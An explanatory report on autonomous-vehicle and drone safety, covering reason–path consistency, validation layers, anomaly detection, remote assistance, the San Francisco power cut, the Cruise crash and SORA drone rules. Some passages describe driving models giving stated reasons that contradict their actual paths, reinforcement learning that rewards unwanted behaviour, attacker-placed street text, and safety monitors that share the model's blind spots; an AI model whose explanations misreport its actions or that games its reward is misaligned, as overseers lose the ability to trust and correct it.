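With ordinary recordings, the planning part could learn to ignore the commitment, because each scene has only one path, which the images are enough to predict. The team therefore generated a path for every decision that was safe and legal in the scene. The same images now came with several correct paths, so the planning part needed the commitment to choose between them.

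On ten simulated routes, the new model's planned path contradicted its commitment in 1.8% of frames. For MindDrive, an earlier model with a language model of the same size, this happened in 83.5% of frames on the full set of routes. When the team forced a different commitment on recorded scenes, the new model's path followed it at least 99% of the time. This is progress on control because engineers or a traffic-light rule can impose "stop" from outside without retraining the model.

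But the car's motion still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the car replans before it finishes carrying out a plan. SimLingo's plans contradicted its decisions far more often, yet the car's motion differed from the stated decision in only 21% of frames. A decision can also be wrong even when the car follows it exactly.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, tried to make a model's output consistent from the scene description through the justification and decision to the path. They trained a second model to detect inconsistencies and used its results as a reward. On recordings from Germany, 61% of outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43% when they rewarded only accurate paths. The paths became slightly less accurate.

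They then edited hazards into 66 scenes, including fires, wrong-way vehicles and falling cyclists. The reasons and the path were both appropriate to the hazard in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Both results are poor, and the difference of about two scenes could easily be chance. Developers can evidently train a model to make its reasons and path consistent much faster than they can train it to handle hazards like these.

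### Invented facts, wording and text in the scene

Of the 50 reasons that Yu and colleagues judged unreliable, 43 contained a claim that the images didn't support. One was an instruction to keep a distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but the vehicle was in the next lane. Reasons for lane changes were especially poor, with only 16 of 42 reliable. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the overall error rate of one third shouldn't be expected on an ordinary drive.

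When a large model invents a fact, a moving car can't ask again as a chatbot user can, but it can check some of the model's claims against its other sensors. If the model's output mentions a vehicle ahead but the lidar measures an empty lane, the car can discard the claim. Lidar can't check claims about meaning, such as whether the person in the road is a police officer.

The wording of a question can affect a model's answer as much as the scene does. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that subtle changes in phrasing could reverse a model's answer about whether the car should stop, while changes in the weather often had no effect. On a measure of how far answers responded to weather, the best model, PaliGemma 3B, scored 39.3% and Moondream 2B scored 13.4%. An unchanged answer is sometimes correct, since a car should stop at a red light in any weather. Both models are also small,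 and larger ones may behave differently. Developers can avoid much of the wording problem by using a fixed set of questions in the car's software and retesting the model whenever someone edits them.

Builders can't simply make a robotaxi ignore text in the street, because it has to read detour notices and temporary signs. A narrow sign detector responds only to the signs it has learned, whereas a general model may also respond to an advert, a slogan on a van, or words an attacker has put there to mislead it. Builders should measure how often irrelevant text changes the vehicle's path, and repeat the measurement for every new version of the model.

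### The validation layer

Makers can't predict everything a large model will do, but they can check each path before the car follows it. A validation layer typically works like this:

1. The driving model proposes a path, with a position and speed for each moment of the next few seconds.
2. The layer calculates whether the car can physically follow it. Taking a bend with a radius of 20 metres at 15 metres a second needs a sideways acceleration of about 11 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide.
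3. It compares the path with the predicted positions of other road users and checks the gaps.
4. It checks the path against traffic law, such as red lights and speed limits.
5. If the path fails, the layer rejects it and the car uses an alternative that passes, such as braking in its lane. The software should prepare this alternative in advance, because there may be no time to look for one after a rejection.

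Waymo describes its own layer as a separate, AI-based system that monitors every proposed path and acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo can run such checks partly because its foundation model outputs readable objects and road elements alongside the path. A network that outputs only steering commands would give the layer much less information.

For the gaps in step 3, Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of formal rules in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rule for following another vehicle assumes the worst case: the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

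*vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*,

where *v* is the car's speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead, *ρ* the response time, *a* the car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the braking the car is sure to apply and *B* the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both vehicles travel at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph), with *ρ* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 5 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The gap is then

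7.5 + 0.25 + 25.6 − 14.1 ≈ 19.3 metres.

If the model outputs a path that pulls in 12 metres behind a van, the layer rejects it. If the van is stationary, the last term is zero and the car needs 33.4 metres.

The safe gap depends heavily on the assumptions. If the van can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, the gap falls to 14.6 metres. A car designed to assume the worst about everyone leaves large gaps, which other drivers then fill. Mobileye's other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places where something may be hidden. Road users would not collide if they all kept to the rules, but people break them, so a car that follows every rule can still be in a crash.

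Aviation uses the same arrangement, called run-time assurance. A simple monitor checks a complex system that engineers can't fully verify, and switches control to a simpler backup when the aircraft nears a limit. The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind that needs no information about the pilot's intentions. It continually calculates an escape manoeuvre and takes over only when any further delay would make the manoeuvre too late.

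The comparison makes cars look better than it should, for two reasons. First, an aircraft about to hit the ground can nearly always escape by pulling up, while a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. Second, aviation engineers keep the monitor simple so that they can verify it thoroughly. Waymo's layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, which may help it judge complicated scenes but makes it harder to verify.

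### A collision-free path can still be wrong

These checks could fail in the case of the burning vehicle with a clear lane beside it. The path past the fire is physically possible, keeps a safe gap and may be legal, so the layer could approve it. To reject the path, the layer would need the same information about fire that the driving model lacked.

A validation layer may also miss floods. Waymo described its layer in December 2025, yet the car in San Antonio drove into floodwater the following April. A flooded lane may contain nothing to collide with, so a validation layer stops a car from entering one only if its rules cover water.

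A safety layer can also fail because it relies on the same perception as the driving model. In Waymo's design, the decoder that generates the paths also supplies signals for checking them. If the foundation model misses a pedestrian, the check may too. A simple test of the raw lidar data for any solid object in the car's way would be more independent.

The opposite mistake is to reject a correct path, as a strict check against traffic law does when a police officer waves a car through a red light. Engineers can add an exception for officers, but the "hard" rule then depends on the general model's interpretation of the scene.

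### Waymo and the end-to-end builders

Waymo objects that nobody can see how a pure end-to-end system decides, and it also doubts that such systems are safe enough. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that they could not meet the company's safety bar "at the scale that we operate". Scale matters because a failure that happens once in ten million miles might never appear in a small test fleet, but Waymo's cars would probably encounter it every few weeks.

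Wayve, a London company that builds end-to-end driving software, thinks the coded rules are the weak point. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). He said human drivers stay safe by adapting cautiously when they don't know what comes next.

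He is right about rules for choosing a path, since nobody can write one for every strange scene. His argument is weaker against rules that only veto a path. A rule against driving into solid objects works as well for a sofa as for an elephant. Vetoes become unreliable when the right action breaks a rule, as when an officer waves a car through a red light.

The companies' designs are also more similar than the argument suggests. Waymo trains its own model end to end, and Wayve's network produces a map of safe and unsafe areas and identifies safe paths. Their main remaining disagreement is whether an independent component should check the result.

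Wayve has also tried to earn trust through language. In 2023 it launched Lingo-1, a model that answers questions about the car's driving. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Fortune (2023) that language was a powerful way to make a driving AI understandable. The later experiments on other companies' models make his claim less convincing, unless Wayve can show that its explanations match what causes the car's actions. Nissan is a Wayve customer, and its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, called Wayve's system the "most advanced" but said it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

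Waymo has the stronger driverless record. Lewis (2026) reported in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that Wayve's first public rides there began in September 2026 with drivers still on board. But Waymo's record reflects its maps, lidar and remote staff as well as its validation layer, so it isn't possible to tell from the record how much that layer contributes. Axios notes that Waymo gains commercially if regulators adopt standards that favour its long head start. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either technology safer than the other.

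Present evidence favours Waymo's case for an independent check, though not every other part of its design. A company with an end-to-end network can add one too, provided the network outputs a path before the car acts on it.

### Does a narrow job remove the risks of a general agent?

Drexler argued that a system with a bounded task has no use for extra resources or for resisting a shutdown. Marcus argued that specialised driving systems won't deceive or blackmail anyone. Both claims seem largely right for a model that outputs only a path for the next few seconds. Such a model can't send messages or spend money. If developers also freeze its parameters and clear its memory between trips, it has no obvious way to carry a plan from one trip to the next.

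Even a narrow system can pursue the wrong goal. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what the designers wanted. If the reward penalises hard braking more heavily than passing close to cyclists, a network may learn to pass close to cyclists. Some driving models also give reasons that contradict their paths, which their designers didn't want. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to reinforcement learning that rewards the path and neglects the stated decision. Foutter and colleagues likewise found that such training often improved the path while the reasons stayed the same or got worse. A narrow job limits the harm a wrong goal can do, but in a car that harm still includes fatal crashes.

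The risk a general model adds depends on what it can output. A model that can only choose hints from a fixed list, such as "fire", "flooded road" or "officer directing traffic", cannot send a phishing email, even if it is able to write one. It can still choose a wrong hint, for example by reporting an officer who isn't there or mistaking a picture of a fire on a poster for a real one. If the model outputs a path instead, these mistakes are harder to catch, because the path doesn't record what the model detected.

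Builders can also treat hints differently according to how much harm a mistake could do. The planner can slow down as soon as it gets a "fire" hint, because a false one usually causes only a delay. If the hint is that an officer is waving the car through, the planner should require confirmation from another source first, because a mistake could send the car into crossing traffic. Hints that make the car more cautious also need limits, since people can exploit a car that stops whenever it seems to detect something odd.

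These limits work only if the model has no other outputs. A model that also talks to passengers, edits a map that the whole fleet uses or writes questions to remote staff can affect events through each of those outputs, so the builder has to apply the four tests to all of them. In Austin, for example, a remote agent's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

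## What to do when the vehicle does not understand the scene

Before the Waymo car in Austin passed the school bus, it stopped and sent a person a question that its software could not resolve. This is a sensible routine, and most driverless services use some version of it.

1. Notice. Software detects that the scene is unfamiliar, or that it can't tell which of several actions is right.
2. Slow down. With a hazard 40 metres ahead, slowing from 13 to 8 metres a second gives the car 4.3 seconds before it must brake firmly, instead of 2.
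3. Ask for help. The car sends a question to a remote person, along with what its sensors detect.
4. Stop safely. If no useful answer comes, the car moves to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.
5. Recover. The car drives on or someone fetches it, and the company deals with the cause.

The order can vary, since a car may stop before it asks for help. Two of the industry's worst public failures happened while cars were asking for help or trying to reach a safer position, one during a power cut in San Francisco and the other in a crash involving the robotaxi company Cruise.

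### Noticing that a scene is unfamiliar

One way to detect an unfamiliar scene is to run several separately trained networks and compare their outputs. If one network's path goes left round an object and another's goes right, at least one of them is wrong. But networks trained on the same recordings tend to share blind spots. They may all plan to drive past a burning vehicle, and comparing their outputs then gives no sign that the scene is unfamiliar.

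Software can also measure how far a scene is from the training data. A network turns each scene *x* into a string of numbers, *e*(*x*), so that similar scenes get similar numbers. The score is the distance to the nearest training scene,

*d*(*x*) = minᵢ ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*ᵢ)‖,

and the car raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Developers might set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary scenes exceed it. This method reacts to anything new, including a harmless mural. It can also miss a police officer's unusual signal, because the picture as a whole resembles thousands of others.

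Developers can prompt a language model to monitor the camera images, or a list of detected objects, for anything that could mislead the car. If a lorry is carrying traffic lights, for example, the monitor can report that they don't apply to traffic. Such a monitor is slow, and it can report problems that don't exist or miss real ones.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha et al., 2024) combines the last two methods. A fast detector compares the current scene with stored ordinary scenes. If it finds an anomaly, it starts a slower language model, which decides whether the anomaly matters and which fallback to use. While the language model runs, the planner keeps the vehicle where it can still carry out any of several fallbacks. The paper tests this method on simulated drones and on driving. Some later driving systems similarly call a large model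 only in difficult scenes.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector can miss a corner case or raise an alarm in an ordinary scene. Because corner cases are rare, most of the alarms are false even when the detector seldom makes either mistake.

Suppose the software checks the scene every ten seconds, and one check in 10,000 coincides with a real corner case, which is about one every 28 hours of driving. Suppose also that the detector catches 99% of corner cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes. These invented rates give the following results for a million checks.

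| | Real corner case | Ordinary scene |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

Only about one alarm in 100 is real, and the car gets a false one every 17 minutes. In general, if corner cases make up a share *p* of scenes, the detector catches a share *c* of them, and it raises false alarms in a share *f* of ordinary scenes, then

share of alarms that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

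Catching every corner case would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

A slower model can check the alarms. If it dismisses 98% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones, 200 false and 94 real alarms remain. About a third are then real, and a false alarm gets through once every 14 hours. But the car now misses six corner cases instead of one. Developers should measure the slower model's error rates on scenes that have already triggered the fast detector, because those scenes look odd and are probably harder to judge than average.

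The response should depend on how reliable the alarm is. Easing off slightly every 17 minutes is tolerable, but braking hard that often would be dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for California legislators, reports that rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022. Unnecessary braking can't explain all of these crashes, but US regulators investigated Cruise over hard braking, and the company issued a software recall.

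### What a remote person can do

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how they use remote staff. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks. His staff also collected figures on delay, which appear in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

| Company | The most a remote person may do | One-way signal delay |
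|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a driving choice | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Suggest a path, or prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
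| Zoox | Suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training. Ordinary requests from its cars range from checking whether the cabin is clean to finding a path around an obstacle. An agent answers one request, usually within seconds, then takes the next from any car in the fleet. Waymo told the senator that cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before the agent answers.

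Markey's office considers signal delay a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That is a good reason to look closely at Tesla, whose remote staff can drive the car. When remote staff only advise the car, a tenth of a second matters little compared with the seconds a person needs to look at the scene, and even less compared with the time a request may wait in a queue.

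Wrong advice is a more serious problem. The companies told the senator that their vehicles would reject unsafe suggestions. A car can reject a path that runs through a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist. It is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question its software couldn't resolve, such as the agent's "No" about the school bus in Austin. For the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone, a company could require two agents to agree before the car proceeds. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 requests. Two people looking at the same blurred image will tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual error rate will be higher, but probably still lower than with one agent.

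Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet that numbered over 3,000 in February, or one for every 43 vehicles, though not all the vehicles are on the road at once. An early draft of a California bill would have required one for every five. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) cites a study by Bogg and Birrell, which found that one person can effectively supervise five to seven vehicles. But the people in that study watched vehicles continuously, whereas Waymo's agents only answer requests, so its finding is of little use for estimating how many agents Waymo needs. That number depends on how often vehicles need help, how long each answer takes and whether requests arrive at the same time.

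### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but in some cases a car would request confirmation from a remote agent before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller power cuts.

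According to a timeline Waymo (2026) later gave a California regulator, traffic lights began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars sat waiting at dark junctions. The sun set at about the same time, although Waymo doesn't connect the two. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

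Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of those ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, is evidently the number of stops, since there weren't that many cars.

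The consequences were still serious. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, so most of the cars could clearly handle them. The trouble arose because a single cause led hundreds of cars to send the same query. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. That is mostly right, but having each car send its own query was also a design decision, and it became riskier as the fleet grew.

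Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as having a power cut, so that cars there need to request help less often. This removes most of the queue, but if a car misjudges a dark junction, an agent is now less likely to catch the mistake.

### Twenty helpers and 800 cars

To see how quickly such a queue can form, suppose 800 cars share 20 helpers, each request takes one minute of a helper's time, and a car waits in place until it gets an answer. The figures are invented, but 800 cars is about the size of Waymo's fleet in the affected area.

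On an ordinary evening, each car sends a request for help once every 80 minutes on average, independently of the other cars. That makes about ten requests a minute, half of what the helpers can handle. If requests arrive at random, standard queueing theory gives a 0.4% chance that a request has to wait, and those that do wait take about six seconds on average to reach a helper.

During a power cut, suppose each moving car asks once every 20 minutes. The fleet would make 40 requests a minute, twice what the helpers can answer. The queue doesn't grow forever, because waiting cars stop making new requests. It levels off when

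stopped cars = *N* − *hT*/*m*,

where *N* is the number of cars, *h* the number of helpers, *T* the minutes of driving between requests and *m* the minutes per request. Here that is 800 − 20 × 20/1 = 400.

| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a minute, if all cars are moving | 10 | 40 |
| Requests the helpers can answer a minute | 20 | 20 |
| Typical wait for a helper | None | 19 minutes |
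| Cars stopped at any moment | About 10 | About 400 |

The number of stopped cars rose fortyfold, although requests per car rose only fourfold. About 150 cars were stopped after ten minutes and more than 300 after half an hour. Even a doubled staff of 40 would barely keep pace with the requests. Sending every car in the region a notice that the power is out could bring requests back to their ordinary level without extra staff, if the notice makes three-quarters of them unnecessary.

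Real queues can be worse, because stopped cars can block others, which may then request help too. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that robotaxis in San Francisco blocked other robotaxis, so helpers may have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

In response, California moved away from a fixed staffing ratio. Governor Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and the official digest of the signed law lists no ratio. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) instead requires companies, from July 2028, to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions and enough staff to respond immediately. Planning for peak demand is the right approach because surges cause the trouble. But each company calculates this maximum from its own hazard analysis. A company that never considers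 a city-wide power cut, or an earthquake that also damages the mobile network, will plan for too few sessions.

### The Cruise crash

A car in San Francisco caused harm by trying to get out of the way, and two years later cars there caused harm by stopping where they were.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. According to Fortune (2024), the car detected her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car started to pull over while she was pinned between its wheels. It dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her.

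After a light knock from the side, pulling over is sensible because it clears the lane. But the car still has to drive to pull over, which is safe only if it has correctly identified what happened. That is least certain after a crash, because sensors may be damaged and a person may be somewhere the cameras can't see.

Cruise then made things worse in its dealings with officials. According to Cruise's summary, a law firm it hired found that staff had played, or tried to play, officials a video showing the dragging but had not pointed the dragging out. The firm did not find evidence establishing that the staff intended to deceive. California took away Cruise's driverless permits, and the company never got them back. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

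Neither "stop where you are" nor "pull over" works as a universal default. A car stuck at a dark junction should usually clear it, while a car that may have hit someone should stay still. Even the roadside isn't always safe, as the passenger whose taxi pulled into a flooded church car park in Atlanta found. A builder could use this order instead:

1. After any impact that might involve a person, stay still until someone confirms that nobody is under or against the car.
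2. Otherwise, leave the junction or lane if the sensors show a clear path to a safer place.
3. If there is no such path, stop in the lane, switch on the hazard lights and alert the company.

The main advantage of the rule after an impact is that it doesn't depend on classifying the crash correctly. It will sometimes block a lane after a trivial bump, but that is much less harmful than dragging someone. Waymo told Senator Markey in 2026 that its cars are designed to pull over when they detect a collision, with or without confirmation from remote staff. It didn't explain in its letter how a car first checks that nobody is underneath. Regulators should ask, and California's rules from April 2026 give them an opportunity, because companies now have to describe how their vehicles reach a minimal risk condition.

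### Getting the car moving again

A car that stops still needs some way to be moved. During the power cut, Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. In August 2025, a highway patrol officer took about half an hour to get into and move an autonomous vehicle stuck near a grass fire by Redwood City, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

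Since July 2026, companies in California have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. They also have to report each time a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it. Each report must include how long the vehicle stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles got stuck at once. That last item should help regulators spot shared causes. But companies don't have to report a car that blocks a junction for 20 minutes and then drives on by itself, so the reports would leave out most of the long stops in the power cut.

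Recovery should also reduce later requests for remote help. Motional uses staff-reviewed paths as training data. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. The cars have evidently improved at driving around obstacles, but these percentages don't show whether the total number of requests fell.

### Does a car that phones a person drive itself?

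Remote staff complicate the claim that a multi-purpose agent does not need general intelligence. When a robotaxi's software can't interpret a scene, the car can rely on the general intelligence of a person in Arizona or the Philippines. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. The companies reply that the car does all the driving and uses the person's input as advice. SAE's standard also separates remote assistance from remote driving, so a car can receive advice and still be level 4.

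Both sides have a point, because a car can depend on people for different things. A car that can reach a safe position when nobody answers needs people only to finish its trip. Aurora requires this of its trucks, which should pull off the freeway safely if no one responds. A car that stays in a dark junction until someone answers also needs people to clear the junction, because even if its passengers are safe, it may be blocking an ambulance.

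Only the remote staff give a robotaxi system general intelligence, so a company's safety record is evidence about the car and staff together. How much credit the car deserves depends on how often a person's answer changes what it does. Markey asked for that figure, and all seven companies refused to give it. Waymo did say that requests per mile have fallen over time, which suggests that the car's share of the credit is growing but doesn't show how large it is.

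A company could measure this by replaying past requests in closed-loop simulation with the answers removed, then counting how often the car does the same thing anyway, how often it gets stuck in a safe place, and how often it blocks traffic or does something dangerous. If the car nearly always did the same thing or got stuck somewhere safe, the claim that it needs no general intelligence for safety would be much stronger.

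General models in a data centre could help with surges of requests, since a company can add computers faster than it can add trained people. But 800 cars that consult the same model could all get the same wrong answer within seconds, whereas 20 people who misread a situation will probably make different mistakes.

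## Applying the same steps to drones

A robotaxi that gets no answer to its question can stand still, even if it blocks a junction. A drone in the same situation keeps draining its battery and has to come down within minutes. Its designers therefore have to decide before take-off where and how it can come down.

### What changes in the air

For most of its flight, a delivery drone has an easier job than a robotaxi. Sixty metres up, there are no traffic lights, school buses or officers directing traffic, and most of the space is empty. The drone mainly has to avoid tall structures, birds, aircraft and other drones. Going round them or stopping short is nearly always right, so the drone needs good detection more than broad knowledge.

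The air makes other things harder. Wind, for one, changes how far a drone can go. A drone that flies at *v* through the air against a headwind *w* needs

*d* / (*v* − *w*)

to cover a distance *d*. At 20 metres a second in still air, 5 kilometres takes 250 seconds each way. With an 8-metre-a-second wind behind it on the way out, the drone arrives after 179 seconds but needs 417 to get home. A rule to turn back at half charge would therefore fail on a windy day.

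Radio links can drop out behind a building, and satellite positioning signals are so weak that walls can distort them and jammers can drown them out. A car that loses both can still follow its lane and stop, but a drone over a lake has no lane to follow, and the water may have no visible features that it can use to work out its position.

### Operating limits in Europe and the United States

European operators of riskier drone flights use a method called Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, wrote the current version (*SORA Main Body 2.5*, 2024). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published it for use on 29 September 2025, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025).

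EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets the targets. Drones should kill fewer than one uninvolved person on the ground per million flight hours. In airspace where pilots keep themselves apart, drones should collide with crewed aircraft less than once per 10 million flight hours. An operator works towards these targets in ten steps, which come down to four questions:

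1. How much harm could the drone do if it fell on this route, given its size, its top speed and the number of people below?
2. How often would it meet crewed aircraft?
3. How strong must the safeguards therefore be, on a scale from I to VI?
4. What evidence shows that the operator has them?

The United States has no equivalent rule in force for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed one, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, and by law had until 7 December 2026 to finish it. On 3 December the final rule was still under White House review, which began in July (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). In the meantime, companies fly under individual exemptions.

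The proposal would keep these drones at or below 400 feet and let manufacturers declare that their designs meet agreed standards. Its most disputed part is a right-of-way rule that would require aircraft that don't broadcast their position by radio to give way to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas. This would remove the drone's legal duty to avoid small aircraft that its equipment may not detect. It would do less to prevent collisions, because a pilot has to spot a small drone before giving way to it. The FAA reopened public comment on the right-of-way rule in January, and Ryan notes that a congressional watchdog later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

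### One delivery route under SORA

Suppose a drone 2 metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres a second, carries parcels from a shop to houses 5 kilometres away. It flies 60 metres above a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre.

EASA's table gives this drone a ground risk class of 6. The class falls by one if most people below are indoors and the drone isn't expected to break through a roof. It falls by another point if the drone has a parachute and there is medium-strength evidence that the parachute works. Air risk runs from a (aircraft extremely rare) to d (aircraft common), and low flights over a built-up area usually start at c. The operator may be able to lower this to b by flying only when or where there is little other traffic.

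The next table combines these classes using the grid that DroneTalks reproduces. The last column follows EASA's rules on who must approve the drone's design.

| Version of the route | Ground | Air | Level | Evidence for the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 6 | c | V | Full type certificate |
| Most people indoors | 5 | c | IV | Design check by EASA |
| Parachute added | 4 | c | IV | Design check by EASA |
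| Quieter airspace as well | 4 | b | III | Designer's own statement may do |
| Same safeguards, busy airspace by an airport | 4 | d | VI | Full type certificate |

The parachute lowers the required level only when the air risk also falls. Near the airport, no amount of safety on the ground helps.

The most crowded stretch sets the ground class for the whole route. If the drone crosses an open-air concert, the class rises from 6 to 8, the credit for people indoors no longer applies, and the level is VI even with the parachute. Flying around the concert is much cheaper than certifying the drone. This is the same remedy as shrinking a robotaxi's domain, but it restricts a drone less because a detour rarely makes a destination unreachable by air.

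SORA's levels depend on what happens when the drone fails rather than on how its software makes decisions, so adding a parachute may help an application more than improving the model. The method leaves out some harms. For example, a drone that cut a neighbourhood's power without hurting anyone would not count against the target for deaths. EASA says that damage to critical infrastructure needs a separate assessment, and that later versions will address collisions between drones.

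### The contingency ladder

SORA distinguishes an abnormal flight, which the crew can still bring back to normal or end safely, from a loss of control, whose outcome "highly relies on providence". Most of the standard responses apply to abnormal flights and are ordered from least to most drastic.

| Step | What the drone must detect | When it is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | Its own position, the wind, anything approaching | Low battery, failed positioning, or an aircraft on its way |
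| Return to base | Remaining energy, headwind, obstacles on the way back | Too strong a headwind, or a hazard between the drone and its base |
| Divert to another base | Which bases are open and within reach | One storm has closed them all |
| Land at a prepared site | The site's marker, and anyone or anything on it | Someone has parked on it |
| Land at once | Flat, dry, empty ground, and any wires above it | Road, water or people below, while the drone can still fly |
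| Open the parachute | Loss of control, and its own height | The drone can still steer, or is too low for the canopy to open |

A drone doesn't always start with the first step. If its battery is on fire, it should land at once, and if a helicopter is approaching, it should usually descend instead of holding position. If the radio link has failed, the drone has to choose what to do by itself.

Holding, returning and diverting mostly require arithmetic about energy, wind and distance. Landing at a prepared site, such as a fenced field the company has already surveyed, requires little more, because the drone only has to find a marker and check that nothing is on it. Landing immediately is much harder, because a playground, a flat roof and a car park may all look level from above without being safe to land on. In October 2025, an Amazon drone made an unplanned landing on a pavement in Goodyear,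 Arizona, according to DroneXL (2025). A company can avoid many of these decisions by surveying enough sites that one is always within gliding or hovering range.

Deploying a parachute requires the least understanding of the situation, but the drone then drifts with the wind. Operators often start with a safety strip on the ground as wide as the drone's flying height, which is 60 metres on the invented route. A drone sinking at 5 metres a second under its parachute takes 12 seconds to land, and a wind of 8 metres a second carries it 96 metres in that time. An operator who added the parachute to lower the risk class therefore has to widen the strip, which may then include more people. EASA's guidance requires operators to check for this.

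### Zipline, Wing and Amazon

The drone delivery company Zipline announced its millionth delivery in April 2024, after flying more than 70 million miles. At about 60 miles an hour, that is a little over a million flight hours. Even with no deaths, that is barely enough to test SORA's target of one death per million hours. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, had made more than 350,000 deliveries by early 2024.

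Wing's drones have encountered corner cases that a car never would. In 2021, Wing paused flights in part of Canberra because nesting ravens were attacking its drones. It did not need to know much about ravens to solve this problem, because it only had to stay away until the chicks had left. In 2022, one of its drones came down on power lines near Brisbane and cut electricity to about 2,000 homes.

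Amazon's recent record is worse. On the morning of 1 October 2025, two of its MK30 drones flew into the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The timeline comes from the US accident investigator's factual reports, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search tool.

- 05:30: a mobile crane arrives at a building site.
- 06:58: Amazon's ground crew makes its morning scan of the rooftops and finds nothing in the way.
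- 07:30 to 08:00: workers raise the crane to about 197 feet.
- 09:49: a drone on a route planned at about 200 feet hits the boom. Its battery catches fire on the ground.
- 09:58: a second drone hits the crane, which is standing still while its operator examines the first strike (NTSB Reports).

The weather was clear and calm, and nobody was hurt. The report on the first drone states no probable cause and does not explain why the drone failed to avoid a large, solid object in daylight.

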